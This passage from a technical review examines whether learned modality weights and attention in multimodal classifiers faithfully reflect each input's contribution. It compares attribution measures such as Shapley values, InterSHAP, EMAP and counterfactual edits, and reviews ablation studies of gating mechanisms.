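where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on the visit, $\beta_j$ is a vector of weights on the positions in its feature, $e_k$ is the code's learned vector, $W$ holds the classifier's coefficients, and $x_{j,k}$ records whether the code is present. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. These contributions add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant. But recurrent networks compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the visits themselves, so deleting the code and running the model again can change the score by a different amount. The formula is exact for a patient whose weights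 somehow stay put.

### When only the combination matters

Responsibility for a decision can't be meaningfully divided into shares on an exclusive-or task, in which the label depends only on whether two inputs differ. Suppose a post's text and photograph can each be cheerful or mournful, and the post is fake exactly when the two clash. Changing either one alone always reverses the correct label, which would make each responsible for 100% of it. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, seeing only one input doesn't help in guessing the label, which would make each responsible for none of it. Shapley-type decompositions would give each input half, but only because they follow a rule that symmetrical inputs be treated equally, and the equal split doesn't show that the label depends on the clash.

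No sum of a text score and an image score can solve this task. Write 0 for cheerful and 1 for mournful, with the text first. Any such sum satisfies

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0),$$

but a correct classifier needs both scores on the left to be negative (real) and both on the right to be positive (fake). The model has to combine the inputs somewhere, and the gate is one possible place. Let the text score be +1 and the image score −1 for every post, so that $s = a_t - a_i$. If the gate sets the text weight to 0.9 when the inputs clash and 0.1 when they match, with the image getting the rest, the classifier is always right. Anyone reading the weights would conclude that the text exposed the fake posts and the photographs vindicated the real ones. In fact both scores are constants, and the clash decides every case.

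Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but milder versions are common. Javed and colleagues describe two tumour patches that each have a moderate attention weight and together are enough for a diagnosis of malignancy. Their joint effect arises in the final classification layers, after the model has applied the attention weights.

### Where the reading is exact

A weight of exactly zero removes a feature if the feature has no other route to the output. Neither condition is easy to meet. Sigmoid and softmax functions can produce small numbers but never zero, apart from rounding. Choi and colleagues mention sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can produce true zeros. IMEX-FND gives features another route, since most of its final feature comes from a sum that its weights don't affect. Even a true zero on the image feature removes only that feature, because the photograph may still affect the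 output through a cross-modal feature or through the other weights. A small weight guarantees a small direct contribution only if the feature effect $z_i$ is also limited. For example, if $z_i$ never exceeds 5 in size, a weight of 0.01 limits the direct contribution to 0.05.

Some classifiers compute a weighted sum of unimodal scores, $s = \sum_m a_m z_m$, where each score $z_m$ comes from one modality alone. Each modality's exact contribution to the sum, including its sign, is then its weight times its score. Kenneth and colleagues' humour and sarcasm classifier is close to this form, because it weights the class scores from separate classifiers. They report mean weights of 0.372 for text, 0.310 for audio and 0.318 for vision on the UR-FUNNY dataset, and say that the weights "determine each modality's contribution". However, the contribution also depends on the scores. Multiplying the mean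 weights by mean scores could still give the wrong mean contribution, since a modality may get more weight on the jokes where its score is high.

The contribution is also measured against a score of zero, which may not be a sensible baseline. If the text classifier gives every post a score of 2, then with a weight of 0.5 the text always contributes 1, even though a post's wording never changes the score. Measuring against the average score instead would avoid this. Contributions can also add up exactly and still misrepresent what decided the verdict, as the exclusive-or gate's +0.9 and −0.1 do.

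Javed and colleagues showed that a model can be made additive with a small change. A standard pathology classifier adds up the weighted patch features and passes the total through a non-linear network. Theirs passes each patch's weighted features through the network separately and adds up the scores, so every patch has a positive or negative contribution to each class. Its accuracy on three cancer datasets was similar to or better than the standard model's. They describe each contribution as the patch's exact marginal effect, but this is true only while the weights stay fixed, because the softmax that produces them depends on all the patches.

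An input's exact contribution can still differ from the effect of removing it. *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (2021) gives a formula for how the output changes when a user removes a patch of an X-ray. If two patches show decay and one would be enough for the diagnosis, removing either one alone doesn't change the diagnosis, even though both have positive weights and scores.

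### Routing or influence?

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that attention shows where a model routes signals, not whether they were decisive. The paper's example is a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. One map highlights the lungs and another the word "cough". Both look sensible, but neither would show if the model had ignored the X-ray altogether.

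Agarwal relies mainly on other researchers' experiments. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that sink tokens in images add much less to a model's internal state than other image tokens, despite the attention they receive. Agarwal also cites Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models, but leaves out Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence that trained attention does pick out informative words. All these experiments concern attention to words or image regions. Agarwal also complains that attention maps give no total for each modality. Modality weights do give these totals, but they can rank the modalities in the wrong order, as they did for the cremation post.

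Agarwal proposes a requirement that any multimodal explanation should meet. Let $\Delta f_m$ be the change in the model's output when a neutral input, such as a blank image, replaces modality $m$, and let $\Delta E_m$ be the change in the explanation for that modality. Then for some constants $c > 0$ and $d \ge 0$,

$$\Delta E_m \ge c\,\Delta f_m - d.$$

A gate that gives every post the same weights would fail the inequality as soon as blanking an image changed the output by more than $d/c$. Agarwal also wants the explanation to stay the same when the model ignores the image, but the inequality allows large changes in that case.

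One natural reply to Agarwal is that a weight is a real part of the computation and therefore explains one step of it. Lopardo and colleagues associate a similar position with Wiegreffe and Pinter, that attention is "an explanation, not the explanation". The reply is correct for modality weights. With everything else fixed, raising $a_i$ by 0.1 changes the linear score by exactly $0.1\,z_i$, so the weight has causal influence, and Agarwal's contrast between routing and influence is too sharp. But the size and direction of that influence depend on $z_i$, which the weight does not include. A developer can use the weight to discover that a gate is stuck near zero, but a moderator deciding whether to check the photograph needs at least the product $a_i z_i$. A model with a linear final layer could display this product with almost no extra computation. FND-CLIP's final network is non-linear and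 has no single $z_i$, so a researcher would have to change the photograph and compare the verdicts to measure its effect.

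## How can a modality's contribution be measured directly?

A researcher can measure a photograph's contribution by replacing it and recording the effect on the classifier's accuracy over many posts or on its score for a single post. Published measures differ in what replaces the photograph, which of these effects is recorded, and how they treat an interaction, the part of the output that depends on the text and the image jointly.

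### Four runs of one classifier

Suppose a classifier gives the cremation post a score of 2.0, where higher means "fake". With only the text intact the score is 0.5, with only the image intact it is 0.2, and with neither it is 0. Write $v(S)$ for the score when the modalities in $S$ are intact. The score then splits into three parts:

$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\emptyset) = 0.2, \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\emptyset) = 0.5,$$

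$$\Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\emptyset) = 1.3.$$

The image alone adds 0.2 to the score and the text alone adds 0.5; these are the main effects. The interaction, which appears only when both are present, adds the other 1.3, or 65% of the score.

Ordinary Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two modalities instead of reporting it separately. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payment among players by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. The image adds 0.2 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.85. The text adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.15.

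Removing one modality from the complete post gives another measure of its contribution. The score falls by 1.5 without the image and by 1.8 without the text, and these losses add up to 3.3, more than the whole score. The image's contribution is therefore 0.2, 0.85 or 1.5 depending on the method, and all three are correct. A moderator who saw only the image's Shapley share, 42%, would not learn that most of the score depended on having both inputs.

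Interactions can also be negative. If the text and the image each give a score of 1.8 alone and 2.0 together, the interaction is −1.6. Removing either one lowers the score by only 0.2, because the other is nearly enough by itself.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) studies models that predict brain-tumour survival from tissue slides and gene activity. It measures contributions to the logarithm of the risk, because converting to the risk itself would create interactions that the model had not learned. For example, if each input adds 1 to the log-risk, there is no interaction on that scale. But the corresponding risks are 1 with neither input, 2.7 with either one and 7.4 with both, which gives an interaction of about 3 (7.4 − 2.7 − 2.7 + 1).

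### Measures for a whole dataset

The Perceptual Score is the simplest of these measures. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, replace only the photograph in each test example with one from another example chosen at random, and record the drop in accuracy. On VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 36.5% with shuffled photographs and to 27.4% with shuffled questions. By this measure, it relied on both, and somewhat more on the question. To compare models on one task, Gat and colleagues divide the drop by the model's accuracy. To compare tasks, they divide it by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

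The score can show that a model does well for the wrong reason. The CSS model answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly on a version of the dataset designed to penalise guessing from the question. It still answered 82.5% correctly when the photographs were shuffled. Its training method had evened out the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers in the training data. When Gat and colleagues trained an older model on the same evened-out answers, without altering any image or question, its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%.

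In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) apply the four-run calculation to accuracies instead of scores. They report a Shapley value for each modality and a "cooperation" value, calculated with the interaction formula. When they classified the sentiment of tweets with pictures, the text's contribution was 64 to 65 on their percentage scale and the picture's was at most 0.5. Cooperation was also close to zero, and a model given only the text did about as well as those given both. They also tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, treating the two sentences as modalities. Cooperation was between 43 and 52 for models that combined the sentences early or throughout, but only 11 for the least accurate model, which combined them at the end.

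EMAP asks whether interactions improve a model's predictions at all. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, pair every text in the test set with every image, which takes $N^2$ runs for $N$ posts. They then replace the model's score for post $i$ with

$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \mu,$$

where $t$ is a text, $v$ is an image and $\mu$ is the average score over all the pairs. The two sums are the text's average score across all images and the image's average score across all texts. Hessel and Lee proved that, over all the pairs, no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the original model in squared error. On the exclusive-or task, where only the clash matters, this projection gives every post the same score.

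The projection cut LXMERT's accuracy on VQA 2.0 from 70.3% to 40.5%, as expected on a dataset built to require both inputs. But on six of seven tasks with social-media posts, such as judging sentiment or predicting popularity, the best interactive model performed about as well after the projection as before. The exception was a task about how far a tweet's text and picture overlap, where the F1 score fell by 2.4 points. On the other six tasks, the projected and original models chose the same label more than 95% of the time on average, about as often as two copies of a model trained from different random seeds. Hessel and Lee concluded that when a complex model beats a simple one, interactions are often not the reason. EMAP does not rank the modalities, though, and interactions that change a score without changing the label do not affect accuracy.

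If text and image contribute equally over a whole dataset, every post may depend on both, or half the posts may depend on the text and half on the image. Modality weights differ from post to post, so checking them requires a measure for single predictions. The Perceptual Score has a version for single predictions, which records how often a shuffled photograph makes a correct answer wrong.

### Measures for one prediction

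Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to accuracy as the basis for a measure. If a model misreads a photograph and answers wrongly, it will probably still be wrong with another photograph, so its accuracy on that question stays at zero. The photograph gets no credit, even though it produced the answer. Their alternative uses only the model's output. They estimate a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word token and image patch by masking random subsets of them. The text's share is then

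$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in I} |\phi_j|},$$

and the image has the rest. The absolute values keep a word that raises the score from cancelling one that lowers it, but they also discard the direction of each effect. There is no term for interactions, because the Shapley values have already divided them among the tokens.

On VQA 2.0, MM-SHAP gave LXMERT an almost even split, with a text share of 51.5%, while the Perceptual Score had indicated more reliance on the question than on the image. Parcalabescu and Frank describe LXMERT as more visual than textual, contrary to Gat and colleagues. But they base this on a text share of 41.9% from a benchmark in which the model judges whether a caption fits a picture, whereas Gat and colleagues had measured question answering. Much of this disagreement may therefore come from the difference in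 tasks.

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) introduced InterSHAP in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. It treats each modality as a single unit and reports the interaction separately. With two modalities, it needs only the four runs described above, so no sampling is necessary. It can be computed for one prediction or averaged over a dataset. *MSCR* (2026) uses the dataset version to argue that a new training method makes audio-visual models draw more on interactions. It reports the interaction as a share of the total, but that share can rise simply because the main effects have shrunk.

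Such percentages also depend on how the interaction is counted. The glioma study gives an example in which the prediction is 1.05, the slides alone give 0.4 and gene activity alone gives 0.6. It lists contributions of 0.425 from the slides, 0.6 from gene activity and 0.025 from the interaction, which makes the interaction's share 2.4%. But the figure for the slides already includes half of the interaction, while the figure for gene activity includes none of it. If the interaction is kept separate from both, the contributions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.05, and the interaction's share is 4.8%. The prediction is still nearly additive, but a twofold difference like this would matter when comparing papers.

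Other methods measure interactions between individual words and parts of the image. *MultiSHAP* (2025) masks words and image patches to estimate an interaction for every word–patch pair. *MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) differentiates the output with respect to a word and then with respect to the parts of the image. This second derivative is zero everywhere if the model is additive. These methods could show that "cremated" interacts with the smiling mouth.

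### What to put in the photograph's place

| Measure | What replaces a missing input | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Score | The same modality from a random example | Loss of accuracy |
| EMAP | Every text and image in the test set, in turn | Accuracy without interactions |
| SHAPE | Zeros, or the most common label if both are missing | Contribution to accuracy, and cooperation |
| MM-SHAP | Mask tokens for words, zeros for image patches | Each modality's share of the token effects |
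| InterSHAP, in the glioma study | The average feature vector of the dataset | Main effects and interaction |

Each replacement measures something different. A blank image shows what the classifier does without a picture, but a classifier that was not trained on blank images may react to the blankness itself. A photograph shuffled in from another example is real but may not match the text. An average feature vector may not correspond to any possible photograph. The glioma study therefore repeated its analysis with shuffled and zeroed inputs to check that the results held.

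Shuffling is especially unreliable for a classifier that looks for clashes between text and image. Parcalabescu and Frank make this point about models that judge whether a caption fits a picture. If a model correctly rejects a caption about a cat under a photograph of a dog, it will also reject the caption under most other photographs, so the photograph seems not to matter. Similarly, if a football match replaced the smiling face in the cremation post, the text and image would still clash, and a fake-news detector could still answer "fake". In a real post whose photograph fits its story, the same swap would create a clash and might reverse the verdict. The classifier compares text and image in both posts, but shuffling would show a contribution from the photograph only in the real one.

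Hu and colleagues showed how much the choice of donor matters. In one of their models for tweets, replacing a tweet's text with text from another tweet reduced accuracy by 65% of its original value. The loss was about zero when the new text came from a tweet with the same sentiment and 97% when the sentiment was different. The ordinary shuffled score is an average of these two results, weighted according to the mix of labels in the dataset.

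### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the blank or shuffled input with a generated one. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), searches for a small edit to the post that changes the verdict and uses the edited post as the reference. For the cremation post, the edit might turn the smile into a look of grief.

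Two diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise or filling in masked text, propose edits to the image and the text. CMA keeps the proposals that make the original verdict less likely, using only the classifier's class scores. It accepts an edited post if the verdict changes and stays changed when a diffusion model adds noise to the image and reconstructs it several times. CMA then runs the classifier on four inputs: the original post, the edited post, the original image with the edited text, and the edited image with the original text. It scores each input by the log-odds of the original verdict, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives that verdict. CMA puts these scores into the formulas for $\Phi_I$, $\Phi_T$ and $\Phi_{IT}$, and averages the results if the search finds more than one edited post.

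To test the method, Hasić and colleagues built classifiers whose dominant modality they knew in advance. Each input paired a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing a number chosen independently of it. They trained an image-biased classifier to report the digit and a text-biased one to report the number, so neither could benefit from the other modality. Both used the language model Gemma 3, which also accepts images, with a small classification network on top. The image-biased classifier reached 95.4% accuracy and the text-biased one reached 100%.

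The researchers then applied CMA and several other methods to 100 inputs per classifier, with three random seeds. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from perturbed inputs, and Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. The researchers added up the scores of the individual pieces for each modality. A hit means the method gave the largest share to the modality the classifier was built to use.

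| Method | Image-biased: image's share | Image-biased: hit rate | Text-biased: text's share | Text-biased: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 97.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Input×Gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 22.7% | 12.0% |

The three methods that failed each favoured one modality on both classifiers. MM-SHAP attributed more than half of the total to the text even when the text was useless, while Input×Gradient attributed 77% to the image when the image was useless. Each method would have had a hit rate of 94% or more if tested only on the classifier that relied on the modality it favoured. A direct measure therefore needs to be tested on classifiers that rely on each modality before it is used to judge modality weights.

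CMA and InterSHAP treat each modality as a unit, whereas the failing methods score many small pieces and add them up, which may explain why they fail. When a method adds absolute values, small errors in the estimates accumulate instead of cancelling, and this inflates the score of the modality with more pieces or noisier ones. SHAPE, which gives only a dataset-level result, also treats each modality as a unit, yet it attributed 87.8% to interaction for the image-biased classifier, although the label depended on the image alone. Perhaps blanking the text disrupted the classifier so badly that it could no longer predict the digit, and the calculation would then have counted that disruption as interaction between text and image.

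The hit rates show that CMA and InterSHAP can identify the dominant modality when there obviously is one, but not whether 87.7% or 91.2% is closer to the truth. They also give no reason to prefer generated references for this purpose, since InterSHAP did equally well without them.

CMA's advantage is that its edits show what in the image or text mattered. In another experiment, Hasić and colleagues stamped a hospital marker on some chest X-rays so that a classifier would learn to treat it as a sign of abnormality. The image's average share was 19% without the marker and 78% with it. InterSHAP distinguished the marked cases from the others just as well, but CMA's edits also identified the marker. In one example, removing it changed the prediction from abnormal to normal. The test was small, with at most ten cases per group.

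The measured shares can depend on which generated reference CMA accepts. CMA searches for edits to both modalities but does not require both to change. If the accepted edit alters only the image, the original and edited texts are identical, so the text's main effect and the interaction are zero. A different edit that also changes the verdict might give the text a large share. The same arithmetic limits a test in which Hasić and colleagues gradually corrupted one modality and its share fell to zero. They acknowledge that this happens by construction at full corruption, and they do not treat the test as proof of faithfulness. CMA also does not check that an original image makes sense with an edited text, so the two mixed inputs can be unnatural.

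Hasić and colleagues state further limits. The results depend on the diffusion models, the permitted edits and whether the search succeeds. An edit that changes the classifier's prediction may still be clinically meaningless. The contributions describe the classifier, not the causes of a disease. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers with planted biases. Generating the references takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, so the method suits audits better than live moderation.

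### Asking the model to predict its own answer

Some vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, still work when one input is missing, so a researcher can leave out the image without inventing a replacement. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, used this to test whether such models can describe their own dependence on each input. They gave a model one input, asked for its answer, and asked what it would answer if it also had the other. Then they supplied the missing input and compared the model's new answer with its prediction.

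They tested ten models on four tasks. One task was to name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. The models predicted that the missing input would change their answer for a median of 9.6% of films, but it changed their answer for a median of 70.1%. On a set of driving questions, with six camera views divided into two groups of three, the medians were 1.8% and 28.7%. The real rate of change exceeded the predicted one in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed.

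When a model flagged one input as insufficient to settle a film's genres, adding the other input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But the models had flagged only 13.9% of the films whose answers changed.

The wording of the prompt explains part of the gap. Javadov and colleagues told models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed that hint for two of the models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Asking for a self-report also changed some answers by itself, but the gap remained when the researchers used the same prompt format for both answers being compared. When they counted film answers with largely overlapping genre lists as unchanged, the real rate of change fell only to 62.9%.

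Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each alone. According to the models' answers, neither input alone would have produced the same genres as both together for 14.3% of films, but the actual figure was 38.0%. A model's answer that the plot summary was enough is therefore poor evidence that the poster did not matter.

On the driving questions, however, self-reports that singled out one group of cameras were better at identifying where the evidence was. They picked the group that human annotations marked as holding the evidence 97.3% of the time. When exactly one group was enough on its own to reproduce the model's answer, it was the annotated group 86.9% of the time. The models could often locate the evidence, but that is different from detecting whether their answers depended on it.

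## Do learned modality weights match what happens when inputs or weights are changed?

Researchers who read modality weights as explanations often rely on averages and selected examples. Kenneth and colleagues describe a clip in which a speaker says the plain words "Happy Tuesday!" in a warm voice. The gate in their humour and sarcasm classifier gives the audio about 90% of the weight. They conclude from cases like this that the gate adapts to each modality's reliability. This is plausible, but it doesn't show what the classifier would have predicted with other weights or without the audio.

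Four studies from 2026 changed the inputs or weights of trained models. None of the models detects fake news, and only one is strictly a classifier, but all of them use learned gates or attention weights to control how much of each modality gets through.

### Three tests that can disagree

For the "Happy Tuesday!" clip, a researcher could leave the inputs unchanged and replace the weights with their averages over the training clips. If outputs stay the same across the test clips, the differences in weight between clips have no effect, and the 90% figure doesn't help explain the output for this clip in particular. Muting the audio would show how much the sound contributed, and adding noise would show whether the audio's weight falls as the audio becomes less reliable.

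| Test | What the researcher changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement | The weights, which become the same for every item | Whether variation in the weights between items affects the output |
| Removal | One modality, which becomes blank or average | Whether modalities with larger weights contribute more |
| Corruption | One modality, which becomes noisy, mismatched or missing | Whether the weight falls when the modality is less reliable |

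A gate can pass one test and fail another. The exclusive-or gate described earlier switches the text's weight between 0.9 and 0.1. Replacing its weights with their averages, 0.5 and 0.5, would give every post a score of zero. The classifier therefore depends completely on the variation in the weights, yet the weights still misrepresent what decided each verdict. Conversely, a gate that gives every post 0.7 for text and 0.3 for image has no variation to remove, but it may rank the two modalities correctly by their average contribution.

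A modality's reliability and its contribution to the score can also move in opposite directions. Suppose noise in a photograph lowers its weight from 0.4 to 0.2 but raises its feature effect from 1 to 4. The lower weight correctly reflects the photograph's reduced reliability, but its contribution, which is the weight times the feature effect, doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Replacing the weights with their average

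*Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied mean replacement to 30 trained models. These models perform segmentation, which means they outline tumours in a scan instead of giving the whole scan one label. The modalities are three types of MRI image: T2-weighted images, which show anatomy, and HBV and ADC images, which are based on the diffusion of water. The gate uses pooled features, as FND-CLIP's does, but it scores each modality separately and ends in a softmax.

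The backbone, the main network that processes the combined features, was nnU-Net (a convolutional network) in half of the models and Mamba (a network designed for sequences) in the other half. Each group of 15 came from five splits of a 1,500-scan dataset and three random seeds. Shu and colleagues measured how much the weights varied between patients, then replaced each patient's weights with the training average. Dice measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, from 0 to 1.

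| | nnU-Net | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights (T2, HBV, ADC) | 0.52, 0.26, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 |
| Standard deviation between patients | 0.0033 | 0.0365 |
| Fall in detection score after replacement | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Fall in Dice after replacement | 0.000 | 0.043 |

The two backbones had similar average weights, so the averages would not have revealed how the backbones differ. On nnU-Net, nearly every patient's weights were within about 0.01 of the average, and replacing them made no notable difference in any of the 15 models. A doctor who saw a patient's T2 weight of 0.52 would learn nothing about that patient. On Mamba, the weights varied about 11 times as much, and replacing them lowered Dice in all 15 models.

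Shu and colleagues conclude that the Mamba gates route information according to the quality of each patient's images. The replacement test shows that the rest of the model depends on the variation in the weights, but the weights could be varying with the scanner or the size of the prostate instead of image quality. As further evidence, Shu and colleagues report that the gated Mamba model's detection score was higher than the plain one's by 0.070 when the HBV images were missing and by 0.034 when the ADC images were missing. But they trained only the gated model with modality dropout, which blanks a random modality during training, so the dropout could account for the advantage.

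Their results on complete scans give some reason to suspect this. Mamba scored 0.649 with neither dropout nor the gate, 0.671 with dropout alone, 0.622 with the gate alone and 0.672 with both. The dropout-only and gate-only scores come from five models each instead of 15, so the comparison is rough. Still, a trained model can depend on its gate even if a model trained without one would have done just as well.

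Shu and colleagues suggest that the backbones differ because convolutional networks already learn to weigh their input channels, which makes a gate redundant, while Mamba has no such mechanism. They did not test this directly, and comparing two backbones that differ in many ways cannot settle it. The average weights also don't fit a simple reading as contributions, because the T2 images get the largest weight on both backbones even though the paper describes the diffusion images as carrying the dominant signal for significant cancer. The diffusion images may get less weight because their features are already larger or because later layers amplify them.

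### Comparing the weights with the effect of removal

*PQFA* treats its gate statistics and its missing-modality experiments as complementary, because the gate statistics describe the fusion step when both inputs are present and the experiments describe what the whole model depends on. In *BioSync*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026) compared these two kinds of evidence directly. Their model scores people for signs of cognitive decline using summaries of heart-rate variability, brain activity (EEG), movement and speech. It turns each modality into one vector, and a learned fusion vector attends to all four. The attention weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are the modality weights. A parallel linear branch adds the original 22 measurements directly to the score.

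The comparison used only simulated people, usually 360 per dataset. The researchers varied how the measurements related to the illness across seven scenarios. In one, speech carried no information, and in another, the quality of each sensor varied from person to person. To remove a modality, they set its measurements to their average in the training data and ran the trained model again. They then recorded how much the AUC fell. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen healthy one.

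Every modality had an average weight between 0.249 and 0.251 in all these scenarios, but removing a modality changed AUC by anywhere from +0.002 to −0.041. When speech was useless, for example, speech and heart-rate variability both had an average weight of 0.250, but removing speech had almost no effect on AUC, while removing heart-rate variability lowered it by 0.037.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues also ranked the four modalities by weight and by removal effect. The correlation between the two rankings, averaged over eight simulated datasets per scenario, ranged from −0.32 to +0.32 across the scenarios, with a mean of +0.07. With only four modalities, averages for unrelated rankings would typically differ from zero by about 0.2, so these results are roughly what chance would produce. They rule out a close match between weight and contribution, but not a weak relationship.

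The weights had more support in an eighth scenario, where the diagnosis depended mainly on an interaction between heart-rate variability and EEG, as in the exclusive-or task, with weak additional signals from movement and speech. The rank correlation was +0.40 with 360 people and +0.70 with 1,440. In the larger datasets, however, the weights ranged only from 0.245 to 0.255, while the removal effects ranged from 0.028 to 0.069. The order of the weights was partly right, but their sizes did not show how much the removal effects differed.

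The linear branch probably explains much of this pattern. In the first seven scenarios, the attention branch accounted for only 11% to 29% of the variance in the model's score, so most of each modality's influence bypassed the weights. In the interaction scenario, it accounted for about half. A plain logistic regression, which has no attention, had nearly the same removal effects as BioSync in most of the seven scenarios.

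Removal is an imperfect standard too. In the simplest scenario, all four modalities reflect one underlying severity, and removal, unlike Shapley-type measures, gives them little credit for information they share. In the simulations, where the true strength of the signal in each modality is known, its rank correlation with the removal effects averaged only +0.37. Because AUC describes a whole dataset, the comparison also doesn't show whether an unusually high weight for one person goes with an unusually large contribution for that person.

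### Making the weights vary

Nearly equal weights could be a result of how the model was trained, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues tried to make them vary more. In the simplest scenario, the standard deviation of a weight across people was about 0.02. Switching the training algorithm to Adam and training for longer raised it to about 0.09, but the AUC fell from 0.874 to 0.769. Changing the attention temperature, which controls how sharply attention distinguishes between modalities, raised the standard deviation to about 0.075 and left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.872. The same changes had similar effects when sensor quality varied between people.

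The temperature result suggests that the variation itself did not reduce accuracy, and that the other settings probably did so for a different reason, such as overfitting. The temperature variant gave patients clearly different weights but was no more accurate than a model that treated them almost alike, so differences between patients' weights are not evidence of useful adaptation. These checks measured only how much the weights varied and how accurate the models were, so they don't show whether the more varied weights matched the removal effects any better.

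### Corrupting a sensor

BioSync's designers hoped that attention would favour the sensors with the clearest signals. To test this, they simulated bursts of interference, such as those from a loose wristband, affecting up to half of a recording on average. In one version the bursts affected heart-rate variability and EEG together. If the weights tracked reliability, a modality's weight should have fallen as interference affected more of its recording. Instead the correlation between the two was close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to +0.02 for heart-rate variability and from +0.03 to +0.06 for EEG.

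The paper's explanation is that the measurements are centred on zero, so noise pushes them up as often as down and doesn't consistently lower the attention score. But more noise lengthens the vectors that attention multiplies, so a faulty sensor could have more influence on the output at the same weight.

The appendices describe a variant with a separate quality gate, whose values had a rank correlation of 0.78 with sensor reliability when reliability varied between people. This gate is in the linear branch, where it multiplies each modality's score by

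$$2\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(\gamma_m + \delta_m q_m).$$

The model learns $\gamma_m$ and $\delta_m$ for each modality $m$ and receives $q_m$, an indicator of signal quality, as an extra input. In the simulated cohort with varying reliability, each sensor had a 35% chance of being degraded. The indicator was 1 for a good sensor and 0 for a degraded one, plus a small random error.

So the gate received something close to the right answer. For any one modality, its value can only rise or only fall as $q_m$ increases, so it ranks people in the same order as the indicator or in reverse. The correlation of 0.78 shows that training found the right direction, but not that a gate can detect a faulty sensor from the measurements themselves.

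The quality gate made good use of the indicator, raising AUC from 0.783 to 0.828, and a gated linear model without the attention branch did better, at 0.845. The researchers added the gate after first feeding the same indicator to the attention branch, which did not change AUC. One advantage of the gate for explanation is that it multiplies a score computed from a single modality, so their product is exactly that modality's contribution to the linear branch.

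These findings about the weights come from simulations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues also evaluated their models on real recordings, but mainly to compare accuracy. On two of those datasets, every model performed at or near chance, so comparing weights with contributions there would have meant little.

### Removing the video from a sentiment model

Better news for gates comes from Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues (2026), in *Segregate, Refine, Integrate*. Their model, SeRIn, rates how positive or negative a speaker is from words, voice and face. It passes audio and video information into a language model through gates of the form

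$$g = \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_g x),$$

where $x$ is one of the vectors that collect information about a modality and $W_g$ is a table of learned numbers. Like the gate in *PQFA*, each one is a vector of values.

Filippakopoulos and colleagues removed the video from all the test clips in CH-SIMS, a dataset of Chinese film and television clips, and recorded how the gates changed. On average, the video gates closed and the audio gates opened, especially in the earlier layers, although the training objective did not specify this response. A third set of gates, which regulate how information already in the model combines, barely changed. The finding fits Agarwal's requirement that an explanation should change when a modality disappears, but the researchers did not test whether the change in the gates matched the change in the output.

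The audio result is hard to reconcile with the published design. SeRIn computes the audio gates from vectors that collect audio information, and it keeps video out of those vectors until the final prediction. Under that design, removing the video could not have changed the audio gates. Perhaps the implementation differs from the description, or the removal altered something else. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the closing of the video gates is stronger evidence than the change in the audio gates.

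A missing video is also an extreme case and easy to detect. Filippakopoulos and colleagues leave open how the gates behave when the modalities conflict, such as when cheerful words come in a bitter tone, which they note is where reweighting matters most. Removing the gates on incoming audio and video and training separate models lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.3% to 84.0% on CH-SIMS and from 87.8% to 87.5% on a larger English dataset. The gates may therefore respond sensibly to a missing input but make little difference to ordinary predictions.

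### Swapping in a mismatched input

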